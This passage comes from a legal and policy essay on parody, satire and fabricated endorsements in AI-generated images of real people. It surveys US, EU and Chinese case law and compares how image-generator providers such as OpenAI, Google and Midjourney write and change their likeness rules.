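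The maker of a fabricated image knows that the event never happened, which seems to make this easy to prove, but a satirist may also expect everyone to see that the scene is invented. The Texas Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004). After officials in Denton County detained a 13-year-old over a violent Halloween story, a Dallas newspaper ran an invented article in which the same officials jailed a six-year-old over a book report. Some readers believed it. The court asked whether the newspaper knew, or recklessly ignored, that people could reasonably take the article as fact, and ruled for the newspaper.

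*Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC* (2001) applied similar reasoning to a digitally altered photograph. *Los Angeles Magazine* took a still of Dustin Hoffman from *Tootsie*, in which he plays a man who dresses as a woman, and put his head on the body of a model in a designer gown and heels. The magazine named the designers. A trial judge awarded Hoffman $3 million, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, finding that the feature was not simply an advertisement and that Hoffman had not shown that the magazine meant readers to think they were seeing his real body.

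An advertiser could not rely on *Hoffman*, because the court treated the fashion feature as editorial content. *Falwell* also cites an earlier Supreme Court case as holding that the actual malice standard does not apply to the right of publicity, so the reach of *Hoffman* is uncertain even outside advertising.

### What a reasonable reader would believe

Deadpan parody is harder to judge than the *Hustler* page. In 2016 Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that copied the name and photograph of the police department in Parma, Ohio. One post advertised jobs and strongly encouraged minorities not to apply. The page was up for about 12 hours, and 11 people called the police about it. Officers arrested Novak, who spent four days in jail before a jury later acquitted him. He then sued, but in 2022 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, decided that the officers had immunity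 because they could reasonably have thought the page unprotected. Novak had deleted comments calling the page fake and had reposted the department's own warning about it.

The satirical newspaper The Onion supported Novak's appeal to the Supreme Court with a partly joking brief that claimed a daily readership of 4.3 trillion. The brief's serious argument was that a parody has to imitate the real thing closely enough to fool readers briefly, and that a label at the top would spoil the effect. The Onion therefore wanted courts to ask what a reasonable reader would conclude, not whether anyone was fooled. The difference matters for The Onion itself, since foreign state media have republished its stories as news.

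The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, so the brief did not change the outcome for Novak. But its main point was fairly conventional, since the Sixth Circuit had also said in an earlier ruling in the case that protection for parody does not depend on whether a few people are confused.

The argument works better for articles than for pictures. An Onion story has a headline, a familiar masthead and several increasingly silly paragraphs, but someone scrolling past a photorealistic image may see only the image. As with a survey, the answer may also depend on whether the court considers the original post or a later screenshot.

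The reasonable-reader standard is also more generous to parody and satire than the test for false endorsement. Confusion among 15% of viewers can support a Lanham Act claim, but a court applying the reasonable-reader standard could easily decide that a reasonable viewer would not have been confused, because 85% were not.

### Parody and satire in copyright law

American lawyers often say that the law protects parody more than satire, a distinction that comes from copyright. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), the publisher of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" sued the rap group 2 Live Crew over a crude version it had refused to license. The Supreme Court decided that a commercial parody can be fair use, meaning a use of a copyrighted work that needs no permission. A parody must borrow from a work to comment on it. Satire, the Court said, "can stand on its own two feet", so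 a satirist who borrows somebody's song to mock something else needs another justification.

Even in copyright, the distinction between parody and satire is not absolute. The Court said satire may qualify as fair use if it is unlikely to replace the original in the market. It asked only whether a parodic character "may reasonably be perceived", and added that a parody does not need a label. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result but warned courts not to let people justify any commercial takeoff as a parody after the fact.

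This distinction does not transfer directly to likeness. A songwriter can mock the police with a new tune, but a cartoonist mocking a senator needs the senator's face. The puppet cartoon is satire under the definition used here, but it borrows nobody's work, so there is no borrowing to justify under *Campbell*. The harms also differ, because copyright protects the market for a work, while false endorsement depends on what viewers believe, and they can be mistaken about a parody as easily as about a satire.

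A distinction like the one between parody and satire still makes sense when an image uses one person's face to attack somebody else. If a picture mocks the supplement industry, the actor shown in it can fairly ask why they were chosen. The satirist should have a good answer, for instance that the actor has promoted similar products.

European copyright law defines parody differently. In *Deckmyn v. Vandersteen* (2014), a Flemish nationalist politician had handed out calendars with a drawing based on the cover of a *Suske en Wiske* comic book. The original cover shows a benefactor scattering coins to a crowd, but in the calendar drawing the benefactor was the mayor of Ghent, and the people collecting the coins were veiled or had dark skin. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery.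 A parody need not comment on the work it borrows from, so this definition covers much of what *Campbell* calls satire.

The Court of Justice added that national courts must strike a fair balance between the parodist and the copyright owner. If the drawing carried a discriminatory message, the comic's owners had a legitimate interest in not being associated with it. That interest concerns apparent endorsement, but it belonged to the comic's owners and not to the mayor, who was not a party to the case. The required noticeable difference is also measured against the borrowed work, so a photorealistic picture of a mayor could meet the requirement if it differed enough from the comic.

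### *Rogers v. Grimaldi* and *Jack Daniel's*

The main free-speech test for false endorsement comes from *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989). Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred* is about two fictional Italian dancers who once made a living by imitating Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire. Rogers sued under the Lanham Act, arguing that the title suggested she had endorsed the film or that it was about her.

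The Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled against Rogers. Its test, which later courts extended from titles to the contents of works, has three steps:

1. The court asks whether the defendant used the name or likeness in an expressive work, such as a film, song or photograph. If not, the ordinary confusion test applies.
2. If so, it asks whether the use has any artistic relevance to the work. Almost any connection is enough.
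3. If the use is relevant, the claim fails unless the use explicitly misleads people about the source or content of the work.

The last step matters most in practice. Rogers had commissioned a survey of 201 likely filmgoers, and 38% thought she had something to do with the film. That figure would have helped her considerably in an ordinary Lanham Act case, but it made no difference here because the title did not explicitly claim that she was involved. The court gave "an authorized biography" as an example of explicit wording, and thought that artistic freedom outweighed the risk of people drawing the wrong conclusion from less explicit titles.

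Judge Thomas Griesa, who agreed with the result, predicted that the distinction between explicitly and implicitly misleading titles would prove "unsound and unworkable". Photorealistic images strengthen this objection. A picture of a singer in a candidate's T-shirt contains no text claiming the singer's approval, but most viewers would find it at least as clear as a written claim. The court developed its distinction for words, and it is not obvious what would make a photograph explicitly rather than implicitly misleading.

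The Supreme Court's *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023) narrowed the *Rogers* test. VIP made a squeaky dog toy shaped like a whiskey bottle, with "Bad Spaniels" in place of "Jack Daniel's". The Court unanimously decided that *Rogers* does not apply when a defendant uses someone else's trademark as its own, to tell buyers who made its goods. VIP conceded that it had used the Bad Spaniels name and design this way. The joke could still count in VIP's favour under the ordinary confusion test, because the Court reasoned that people are less likely to think a company is mocking its own product (quoted in IPWatchdog, 2023).

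The Court did not decide whether *Rogers* was right in other situations, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to urge lower courts to handle it with care. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned them that surveys in parody cases can measure mistaken beliefs about the law. The "Michelob Oily" survey may have done so.

When the case returned to Arizona, the trial court decided in January 2025 that buyers were unlikely to confuse the toy with the whiskey, partly because the parody was so clear. VIP still lost on a separate claim that it had harmed the reputation of a famous trademark. IPWatchdog's *Whiskey, Soup, Parody and Politics* (2025) quotes the judge's observation that the same crude qualities decided both claims.

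Lower courts have since refused to apply *Rogers* to several other products presented as parody or satire. In *Vans v. MSCHF* (2023), the Second Circuit refused to apply it to a distorted version of a well-known skate shoe. In *Yuga Labs v. Ripps* (July 2025), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to digital tokens sold by an artist who said he was satirising the Bored Ape token collection. His tokens were linked to the same images as the originals, but the court left the question of confusion for trial.

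The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result five days later in a case about a person's likeness. Vicky Vox, a Hollywood drag performer, claimed that the animated Netflix comedy *Q-Force* had copied her hair, make-up and signature folding fan for a silent background character. The character appears in a roughly ten-second scene, part of which Netflix used in a teaser. Friends and fans contacted Vox, confused about whether she was involved. In *Hara v. Netflix*, Judge Gabriel Sanchez (2025) wrote for the court that *Rogers* still applied because nothing about the character suggested that Vox was the source of the series. The claim failed because Netflix had made no explicit false statement. MSK's *Hara v. Netflix, Inc* (2025), a law firm's note on the ruling, emphasises that even substantial evidence of confusion would not have changed the result.

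### Transformation and balancing in publicity law

The *Rogers* test does not settle a publicity claim, which requires no proof of confusion. Two Ninth Circuit rulings from the same day in July 2013, both about Electronic Arts video games, illustrate this best. Jim Brown, a retired football star, lost a false-endorsement claim over his likeness in *Madden NFL* because of *Rogers*. The court allowed Sam Keller, a former college quarterback, to continue his publicity claim over *NCAA Football*.

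The judges decided Keller's case under California's transformative-use test, which the state's supreme court adopted in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001). Gary Saderup had sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. The state court asked whether the likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or its "very sum and substance". Saderup lost because his drawing, though skilful, was a conventional portrait of the three men. The court added that in close cases, judges should ask whether the work's economic value comes mainly from the fame of the person depicted.

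In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003) the same court applied the test to a comic book whose villains, the half-human, half-worm Autumn brothers, had the long white hair and pale faces of the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. The comic was plainly transformative. The court said it made no difference whether the work was parody, satire or anything else, so the distinction in *Campbell* does not affect this test.

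Keller's avatar had his height, weight, jersey number and home state, and it played football, the activity he was famous for, in a realistic stadium. The Third Circuit had reached the same conclusion two months earlier about Ryan Hart, a quarterback at Rutgers University. Players could edit Hart's avatar, but the court thought this did not help Electronic Arts because the avatar still started as an accurate copy. Image generator providers may face a similar argument if their models produce an accurate face by default.

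The Tenth Circuit, whose states include Oklahoma and Colorado, took a different approach in *Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1996). Cardtoons designed trading cards that caricatured baseball players, including "Treasury Bonds" for the highly paid Barry Bonds. The cards violated Oklahoma's publicity statute, which had no exception for parody. The court therefore weighed the value of the speech directly against the reasons for a publicity right, and ruled for Cardtoons.

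The players' interests carried little weight. They already earned large salaries, so losing a little licensing income would hardly discourage anyone from playing baseball. Few celebrities would license mockery of themselves, so a licensing market would not supply cards like the ones Cardtoons was selling. The court treated the cards as commentary on public figures and gave them full protection even though Cardtoons meant to sell them, because the cards were the speech itself rather than advertisements for another product.

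The Californian test is easier to apply to a picture because a judge can start by comparing the picture with the person. Balancing requires a judge to guess about incentives, but these guesses usually favour the satirist, even if the picture leaves the person's face unchanged.

### Whether the transformation test disfavours photorealistic satire

The Autumn brothers passed the transformation test partly because they looked so unlike the Winters. In 2018 a California appeals court ruled against the actor Frank Sivero, who said a gangster in *The Simpsons* was based on him. Loeb & Loeb (2018) reported that the trial court had called the use transformative as "lampoon, parody, and caricature". A satirist using an AI image generator may instead want an accurate face, so that the joke lies in what the person is doing. If courts look for visible alteration, this satirist is worse off than a cartoonist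 making the same point.

The best reply is that the test applies to the whole work, not just the face. In *Comedy III* the court said that transformation could take many forms, from factual reporting to subtle social criticism, and gave Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits, which start from photographs, as an example. *Hart* supports this more directly. One edition of the game included a real photograph of Hart in a montage, and the Third Circuit thought the montage added enough meaning for the First Amendment to protect the photograph, although nobody had altered Hart's face. In 2018 a California court also rejected Olivia de Havilland's publicity claim over a television drama that portrayed her realistically. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expected that ruling to persuade courts elsewhere.

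Courts also have reasons not to prescribe a style. Tushnet (2022), in *MGFB Properties, Inc. v. Viacom Inc*, summarises an Eleventh Circuit ruling on a reality show's title. The court thought judges should not decide what expression is necessary, including how much realism a work needs. *Hustler*'s "caricature" of Falwell also used an ordinary photograph, and all the distortion was in the text.

This reply is persuasive for a picture that contains a recognisable joke. It is less persuasive for a portrait-like image in which the face takes up most of the frame and the satire depends on a caption that may get separated from the image. Even if the law is neutral about style in theory, a realistic satirist may win only after an expensive trial, because whether a work is transformative is often a question for a jury.

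### Rulings on AI likenesses

Few courts have applied these tests to AI likenesses, and the most relevant rulings do not involve satire. In the Ninth Circuit's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc.* (2024), the reality television contestant Kyland Young sued the maker of Reface, an app that lets users put their own faces on celebrities' bodies in video clips. The free version added a watermark with the app's name, which Young said turned the clips into advertisements for the paid version. The court refused to dismiss the case because it thought a jury could find the clips not transformative, since they showed Young in the roles he was known for, even though the user's face had replaced his own. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and it came early in the case.

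In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), voice actors claimed that a company had cloned their voices with AI. A federal judge in New York dismissed their false-endorsement claims but let claims under the state's publicity statute continue. The estate of the comedian George Carlin sued in January 2024 over an hour-long AI imitation of his stand-up. That case might have tested parody more directly, but the parties settled within months. *Kohls v. Bonta* involved AI parody, but it was a challenge to a state law, not a claim by the person depicted.

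Vox's state-law case is relevant even though artists drew the character. Vox pursued publicity claims in state court after losing in federal court, and the trial judge let them proceed because the series used her likeness without commenting on her. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Hara v. Netflix* in March 2026, holding that the likeness was one of many raw materials in a larger story. A work may therefore be protected even if it doesn't mock the person. Ball, Culp and Beldham, in *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California*, suggest that the same reasoning would protect background characters in video games. It would give less protection to the typical AI image of a celebrity, where the celebrity is the subject. The decision is also unpublished, so California's court rules generally prevent parties from citing it.

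### The four specimens

The puppet cartoon passes every American test. Nobody would take it literally, the drawing is the cartoonist's own expression, and the senator would never have licensed it. The main risk is the accompanying text. A caption alleging that the senator took $50,000 for a particular vote would be a statement of fact, and the cartoon would not protect it.

The seller has no serious parody defence for using the supplement photo. It ridicules nobody, and it advertises an ordinary product, so *Rogers* doesn't apply. A seller who called it a spoof only after receiving a lawyer's letter would be making the kind of after-the-fact parody claim Kennedy warned about. A prankster might have a stronger defence, particularly if the actor is known for attacking supplements and the joke is that the picture contradicts this. But viewers who didn't know the actor's views would think the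 picture was real, and a court might well conclude that the prankster knew they would.

The tests do not fully cover the candidate photo. The picture makes a believable false statement of fact, that the singer wore the shirt, and its maker knows it is false. The "satire" mark does not change this, because the content of the *Hustler* page was itself unbelievable, unlike that of this picture. But libel also requires harm to reputation, and supporting a mainstream candidate does not usually damage a person's reputation. The singer may have to sue for false light instead. That tort covers highly offensive falsehoods that are not defamatory, but some states do not recognise it. *Rogers* also fits badly, because it deals with mistaken beliefs about who approved a work, whereas the singer's complaint is that people will think the singer endorsed the candidate.

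A 2025 dispute over a similar claim ended without a ruling. Shelby Campbell, a congressional candidate in Michigan, put the slogan "Soup for Change" on a copy of the Campbell's soup can and defended it as parody and political speech. The soup company sued in October. IPWatchdog reports that the candidate settled, agreeing to stop using the design and not to imply that the company supported the campaign.

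The tests differ most on the mock advertisement. If a comedian posts it, the result under *Falwell* depends on whether a reasonable viewer could believe that the billionaire sells the product and, if so, whether the comedian knew this or recklessly ignored it. *Rogers* should also protect the comedian, but a good imitation of an advertisement makes explicit claims, as real advertisements do. If the text under the billionaire's face reads "I use it every day", a court applying *Rogers* literally could call it explicitly misleading. It would be more sensible to treat the line as part of the joke, but the opinion gives little guidance on explicit statements that nobody is supposed to take seriously.

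The comedian's chances under publicity law depend on the court. In California, the billionaire would argue that an exact copy of a famous face is the sum and substance of the picture. The comedian would reply that the substance is the absurd product and that the face is raw material. If the case were close, the court would ask how much of the picture's value came from the billionaire's fame, which is a difficult question for anyone who depicts a famous person. The comedian would win much more easily under *Cardtoons*, because the billionaire is the target of the joke and would probably not have sold permission.

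If the razor company posts the same picture with its logo in the corner, it can no longer rely on *Rogers*, and the joke becomes one factor in the ordinary confusion test. On the publicity claim, *White v. Samsung* favours the billionaire in the Ninth Circuit. The razor company would have a better chance in the Tenth Circuit, which said in *Cardtoons* that it disagreed with the result in *White* and sided with the dissenting judges.

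## Writing the rule: how image generator providers' policies compare

Providers write their own rules about real people, and a user who breaks one can lose their account even if the picture is lawful. Most providers cover the whole subject in a line or two, though courts have written long opinions about a single caricature.

OpenAI's rules are in two documents. Its *Usage policies* (2026) apply to all its products, and its *Service terms* (2026) add conditions for particular features. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers any Google product that refers to it. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) governs Grok and used to appear under the name xAI. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* apply to every image its users make, including private ones. Adobe's *Generative AI User Guidelines* cover the AI features in its design software. Black Forest Labs, a German company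 that lets people download some of its FLUX image models, divides its rules between its *Usage Policy* and its *Website and FLUX Terms of Service*.

| Text and date | What users may not do | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies, effective 20 November 2026 | Use a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity"; impersonate; defame; campaign politically | Consent and deception combined; political purpose |
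| OpenAI, service terms, updated 13 November 2026 | Use "Visual Capabilities" to reproduce anyone's likeness without express consent | Consent |
| Google, modified 17 December 2024 | Impersonate a living or dead person without explicit disclosure, "in order to deceive"; insult others. Google may make exceptions, including artistic ones | Deception; offence |
| Midjourney, undated | Make "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures"; try to influence an election; deceive anyone | Offence; political purpose; deception |
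| SpaceXSI, effective 14 August 2026 | Engage in "Deceptively impersonating a real person"; violate publicity rights; defame; portray someone in a false light; fabricate endorsements | Breach of law; deception |
| Adobe, guidelines | Spread deceptive content that could lead to real-world harm; violate privacy rights | Deception; breach of law |
| Black Forest Labs, usage policy | Engage in unlawful impersonation, including unlawful use of a likeness | Breach of law |
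| Black Forest Labs, terms of service | Depict identifiable people without having obtained their consent | Consent |

A rule can depend on whom the picture shows (identity), whether that person agreed (consent), whether the picture misleads anyone (deception), whether it insults someone (offence), whether it serves a campaign (political purpose) or whether it breaks a law. None of the clauses above relies on identity alone, though Adobe's software may. In the Adobe user forum thread *Limitation of Adobe Generative AI User Guidelines*, someone told a departing customer that Firefly, Adobe's image generator, blocks likenesses of all public figures, living or dead, and suggested trying other companies' models for satirical pictures of politicians. This reply is not an official statement of Adobe's policy.

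### What the wording covers

The words "satire" and "parody" do not appear in the OpenAI, Google, Midjourney or SpaceXSI texts. Users have to infer from rules about deception, insult or consent whether they may mock a public figure.

Google's policy gives a satirist the best argument for an exception, because Google may allow one for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which announced that wording, also mentioned journalistic uses. But Google doesn't commit to granting any exception, and a user can't know beforehand whether a cartoon qualifies.

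OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, a technical document about the model's tests and safeguards, lists some less common categories that the safeguards should protect against. They include "religious satire", next to "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". Much political satire deliberately shows people in a compromising way, so it could fall under the second category. A list of test categories is not a rule for users, and OpenAI may mean something narrower than it wrote. But a user who had read only the usage policies would not know that religious satire might be a problem.

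Only SpaceXSI mentions fabricated endorsements. It lists them with documents, records, credentials and signatures, so the word could refer only to written approvals, but its ordinary meaning also covers a picture of an actor with a jar of pills. The other companies would have to rely on their clauses about fraud, deception or likeness.

Several policies also rely on the word "impersonation". Someone who uses a clone of a singer's voice to phone voters is impersonating the singer, but someone who makes a picture of the singer in a campaign T-shirt is not obviously pretending to be anyone. A provider would probably interpret the word broadly, but it is an odd choice for a rule that has to cover fabricated endorsements.

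OpenAI's phrase "confuse authenticity" has a related weakness. It plainly covers a viewer who mistakes a synthetic photograph for a real one, but less clearly covers someone who knows that the Uncle Sam poster of Taylor Swift is a montage and assumes that she approved it. It does not cover the pictures of invented Swift fans, which OpenAI would have to treat as deceit or political campaigning.

OpenAI's service terms look much stricter, but their scope is uncertain. They define "Visual Capabilities" as the models' ability to accept images and videos as inputs, and bar using those capabilities to reproduce a likeness without express consent. Read literally, the ban stops a cartoonist from uploading a senator's photograph but not from typing the senator's name. The heading, "Image and Video Capabilities", suggests that OpenAI may have meant to cover both. The scope matters because the service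 terms prevail over a user's main agreement with the company if the two conflict.

Black Forest Labs applies a different test in each of three documents. The test in its usage policy depends on the law, while its terms of service require users to guarantee that they have the consent of any identifiable person they depict. Its *EU Developer Terms of Service* define a deepfake by its "intent or likely effect" of deceiving people. People who download FLUX.1 dev, one of the company's open-weight models, get a licence instead. The licence lets them use the resulting images for any purpose it does not expressly prohibit, including commercial ones, and makes them solely responsible for the results.

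Chinese providers have less freedom to choose a rule. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, generally prohibits making, using or publishing a person's image without consent, and specifically prohibits forging someone's likeness with information technology. Its list of permitted uses includes news reporting but not parody. Regulations on "deep synthesis" services, in force since January 2023, require companies that offer face or voice editing to prompt users to get separate consent from the person they edit. They also prohibit using these services to harm the nation's image. A Chinese version of the puppet cartoon could therefore violate both a consent rule and a political rule, even if it deceived nobody.

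### How each trigger treats the specimens

Applied alone, the triggers give very different results.

| Trigger | Puppet cartoon | Supplement photo | Candidate photo | Mock advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Consent | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Deception | Allow | Refuse | Probably refuse | Depends on intent or effect |
| Offence | Probably refuse | Allow | Probably allow | Probably refuse |
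| Political purpose | Depends on the wording | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Breach of law | Allow | Refuse if the seller uses it | Uncertain | Depends on who posts it |

A rule based on identity and a rule based on consent give the same results here because none of the four people agreed to the picture. The results differ when someone has agreed. For example, a supplement company with a signed contract could picture its actor under a consent rule, but not under a rule against all public figures.

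Providers mostly take the user's word that the person depicted has consented, so a consent rule mainly stops honest users. Black Forest Labs, for example, asks users to "represent and warrant" that they have consent. A seller who is willing to fake an endorsement will presumably also lie about consent. An honest cartoonist can't give that assurance about a senator who hasn't agreed to be mocked and never will.

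A rule against offensive images gets these examples almost exactly backwards. It allows the supplement photo, which insults no one and may even flatter the actor, but could block the puppet cartoon, which accuses a senator of corruption and is meant to sting. Midjourney's separate ban on deception covers the supplement photo, but someone could still call the cartoon "inflammatory". Google's ban on "the insulting of others" could also block the cartoon unless the company grants an exception.

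A rule about deception comes closest to separating satire from fabricated endorsement, but providers disagree about whether to judge the user's purpose or the picture's effect. Google judges purpose, so a comedian who made the mock advertisement as a joke would comply even if some viewers believed it. Under OpenAI's rule, the comedian would need the billionaire's consent, because the test is whether the use "could" confuse, and almost any photorealistic picture could confuse somebody. Midjourney bars both attempts to deceive and actual deception, so a user could break the rule without meaning to if the picture later deceived a stranger.

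Purpose is a fairer test for the user than effect, but it is harder for the provider to judge from a prompt. Effect is at least partly visible in the picture. Google's condition about explicit disclosure is a compromise, since it gives honest users a way to show good faith. But a user could satisfy it loosely. In the candidate photo, viewers could learn from a small "satire" mark that somebody is joking, but not that the singer never wore the shirt.

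A rule based on political purpose covers the candidate photo without requiring anyone to decide whether viewers will believe it, which is an advantage in the weeks before a vote. But Midjourney bars images that try "to influence the outcome of an election", and a cartoonist who draws a senator as an oil company's puppet in October very likely hopes to do that. OpenAI's narrower term, political campaigning, gives an independent cartoonist more room, though its ban on election interference could be read to prohibit some of the same cartoons. Neither company's political clause covers the supplement photo.

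A rule that depends on the law allows as much satire as the law does, and its scope would change automatically if the NO FAKES Act or the Danish bill passed. It is also unclear wherever the law is unclear. SpaceXSI bars users from portraying a person in a false light, so a user in a state that doesn't recognize false light claims could lose an account over a picture that nobody could sue over.

Most companies combine several triggers, and the strictest one determines what is allowed. The clearest example is the puppet cartoon, which passes every American legal test and deceives no one, yet on a literal reading may break Google's rule on insults, Midjourney's on inflammatory images and Black Forest Labs' on consent. OpenAI's usage policies and SpaceXSI's policy place little or no restriction on it, as long as the accompanying text does not defame the senator. All of these companies have grounds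 to refuse the supplement photo. The companies therefore largely agree about commercial fakes but agree very little about mockery. That disagreement seems to be a by-product of the drafting, since Google is unlikely to have intended to ban political cartoons.

A company's filters may differ from its written policy, and companies probably rarely enforce some of these clauses against cartoonists. A vague rule is still a problem when nobody enforces it, because the company can cite it to refuse any picture it would rather not be associated with.

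### OpenAI's changes of rule

OpenAI has tried identity, an opt-out and consent in turn, and has left a longer record of its reasons than its competitors have.

In October 2023 OpenAI released DALL·E 3, an image generator built into ChatGPT, with safeguards meant to prevent any picture of a public figure. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) cites misinformation and "ethical questions around consent and misrepresentation" as reasons for the decision. ChatGPT refused some requests and rewrote others to remove the name. One test prompt asked for Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, wearing a floral shirt and playing the ukulele. The system kept the ukulele but changed "Kim Jong-un" to "a political leader", which made the prompt harmless but removed the joke about North Korea.

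The rule affected a small share of use. In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures, which it put at under 2.6%. Some came from prompts that didn't name anyone, such as a request for a famous pop star.

OpenAI reversed the default in March 2025, when it replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o's built-in image generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) said the company would no longer block images of adults just because they were public figures. It would still refuse images that broke its other rules, such as those on violence or erotic content, and public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI expected the change to help "educational, historical, satirical and political speech".

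In Reservoir Samples, Joanne Jang explained OpenAI's policy partly in terms of fairness. She thought the lines between news, satire and the interests of the person depicted were blurry, and she wanted one policy for everyone, whatever their status. A special rule for public figures would have required OpenAI to decide who was "important enough" to count as one. OpenAI avoided that decision by using an opt-out list open to everyone.

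Jang's colleagues often asked whether better tools for making memes were worth having if people could use the same memes to hurt someone. She came to think the question was badly framed, because it assumed that ordinary enjoyment had to be justified against a hypothetical worst case. Nobody sees the jokes that a refusal prevents, so a company that counts only visible harms will refuse too much. This is a good reason to allow the puppet cartoon, but a much weaker reason to allow the supplement photo, where the worst case is also the most likely use.

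The reaction was mixed. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, wondered whether there would be a stampede of public figures opting out. The technology site BGR objected to how easily ChatGPT could now make deepfakes, and recalled Scarlett Johansson's complaint about a deepfake video from the month before. The video showed Johansson and other Jewish celebrities in T-shirts attacking Kanye West over his antisemitism. Johansson opposed antisemitism too, but she had not agreed to appear, so the endorsement was fabricated even though she may well have supported the cause. The video did not come from OpenAI, so opting out there would not have stopped it. A person who wants to avoid such videos has to find and ask every provider, and still cannot reach people who run an open model at home.

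OpenAI's July 2025 guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), added a distinction between prompts and uploads. OpenAI told users not to edit pictures of any real person without explicit consent, but said they could often generate a public figure from a text prompt, and linked to an opt-out form. So a user needed an actor's permission to alter a photograph of the actor, but not to describe the same scene in a prompt. The distinction makes some sense for private people, whom a model can usually depict only from an upload, but less for famous people, because the two methods can produce much the same picture.

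OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a stricter rule. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI did not support making videos of public figures from text, and blocked real people generally unless they had joined through a feature called cameo, which let them decide who used their likeness. This opt-in rule was the opposite of ChatGPT's default for still images.

In practice, the restriction did not cover many famous people who had died. MPR News (2025) reported that users had recreated Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams. Williams's daughter asked people to stop, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Blocks Users From Making AI Videos of Martin Luther King Jr* quotes Bernice King's reply: "I concur concerning my father. Please stop." On 16 October, OpenAI blocked videos of King at his estate's request after what it called "disrespectful depictions", according to Entrepreneur's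 *OpenAI Is Prohibiting Sora Users From Generating Videos of Martin Luther King*. Because the estate had to ask, the rule for the dead was in effect an opt-out, whereas living people had to opt in before users could depict them.

A rule against deception would not have covered this complaint, because few people would think that King, who was murdered in 1968, had made a new video. His family objected to the indignity, and OpenAI accepted that as enough reason to stop.

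The actor Bryan Cranston's complaint concerned enforcement. OpenAI had required living people to opt in from the start, but users of the first, invitation-only release generated Cranston's voice and likeness anyway. He took the matter to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* quotes him as worried about "all performers whose work and identity can be misused in this way". In a joint statement on 20 October with Cranston, OpenAI and several talent agencies, SAG-AFTRA (2025) said that OpenAI had expressed regret for the "unintentional generations". OpenAI strengthened its safeguards but did not need a new rule, because the union wanted the opt-in rule it already had.

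By March 2026 OpenAI had made the consent system more elaborate. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) said users could animate photographs of friends and family after attesting that they had consent. Public figures remained off limits unless they had joined through the cameo feature, by then renamed "characters". Those who joined could also turn on a stricter setting, which limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of "embarrassing situations". The setting is reasonable for someone letting friends use their likeness, but for a politician it would amount to permitting only flattering videos.

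OpenAI published that description on 23 March and announced the next day that it was closing Sora, as AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the version for outside developers. The service terms of November 2026 still refer to the Sora feed and cameos.

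OpenAI's position on still images now combines older and newer statements. The likeness clause is more than a year old, since it appears in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed in early October 2025. The November 2026 revision of the policies dealt mainly with other matters, such as using OpenAI's models to train competing ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, says that convincing deepfakes of real people, including political deepfakes, violate the usage policies. OpenAI launched a newer version of the image generator on 4 November, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports total use of 4 billion images a week.

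The opt-out has become hard to find. OpenAI does not mention it in the November usage policies or service terms, or in the system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, and does not seem to have announced its end. The opt-out is probably still available, but a senator or actor reading the current rules would not learn that it exists. This is a serious defect, because the opt-out only works if people ask for it.

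### Consent or a veto over satire

The first reason to require consent is to protect performers' livelihoods, but a consent rule is also easier to administer, because the provider does not need to judge whether a joke is funny, what the user intends or how a stranger will understand the picture. Consent also deals with harms that do not depend on anyone believing the picture, such as those in the King dispute, where neither a label nor obvious absurdity would have helped anyone.

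However, the people with the most reason to opt out are often those satirists have the most reason to mock. The appeals court in *Cardtoons* noted that celebrities seldom license ridicule of themselves, and politicians are unlikely to be more willing. The opt-out in the March 2025 addendum has no condition about satire, so a head of state could use it as easily as an actor. If the provider keeps the opt-out list private, voters would find that they couldn't generate an image of their senator, but not that the senator had opted out.

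Midjourney's treatment of Xi Jinping shows that a provider may shield a ruler from satire without being asked. In March 2023 the Washington Post reported that Midjourney's users could make pictures of Joe Biden, Vladimir Putin and other leaders, but not of Xi. David Holz, the company's founder, had told users the year before that political satire was not acceptable in China. He thought satire could endanger Midjourney's users there, and that their access to the technology mattered more than other people's ability to make satire.

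Holz's concern for Chinese users had a basis, since people in China do go to prison for mocking Xi. But the block applied to everybody, including satirists in countries where the joke was legal. Blocking the same prompts only for users in China would have met at least part of the concern. The policy also treated leaders unequally. Midjourney would not draw a cartoon of Xi, but that same month people used it to make photorealistic pictures of Donald Trump struggling with police officers, which some viewers took for news of an arrest.

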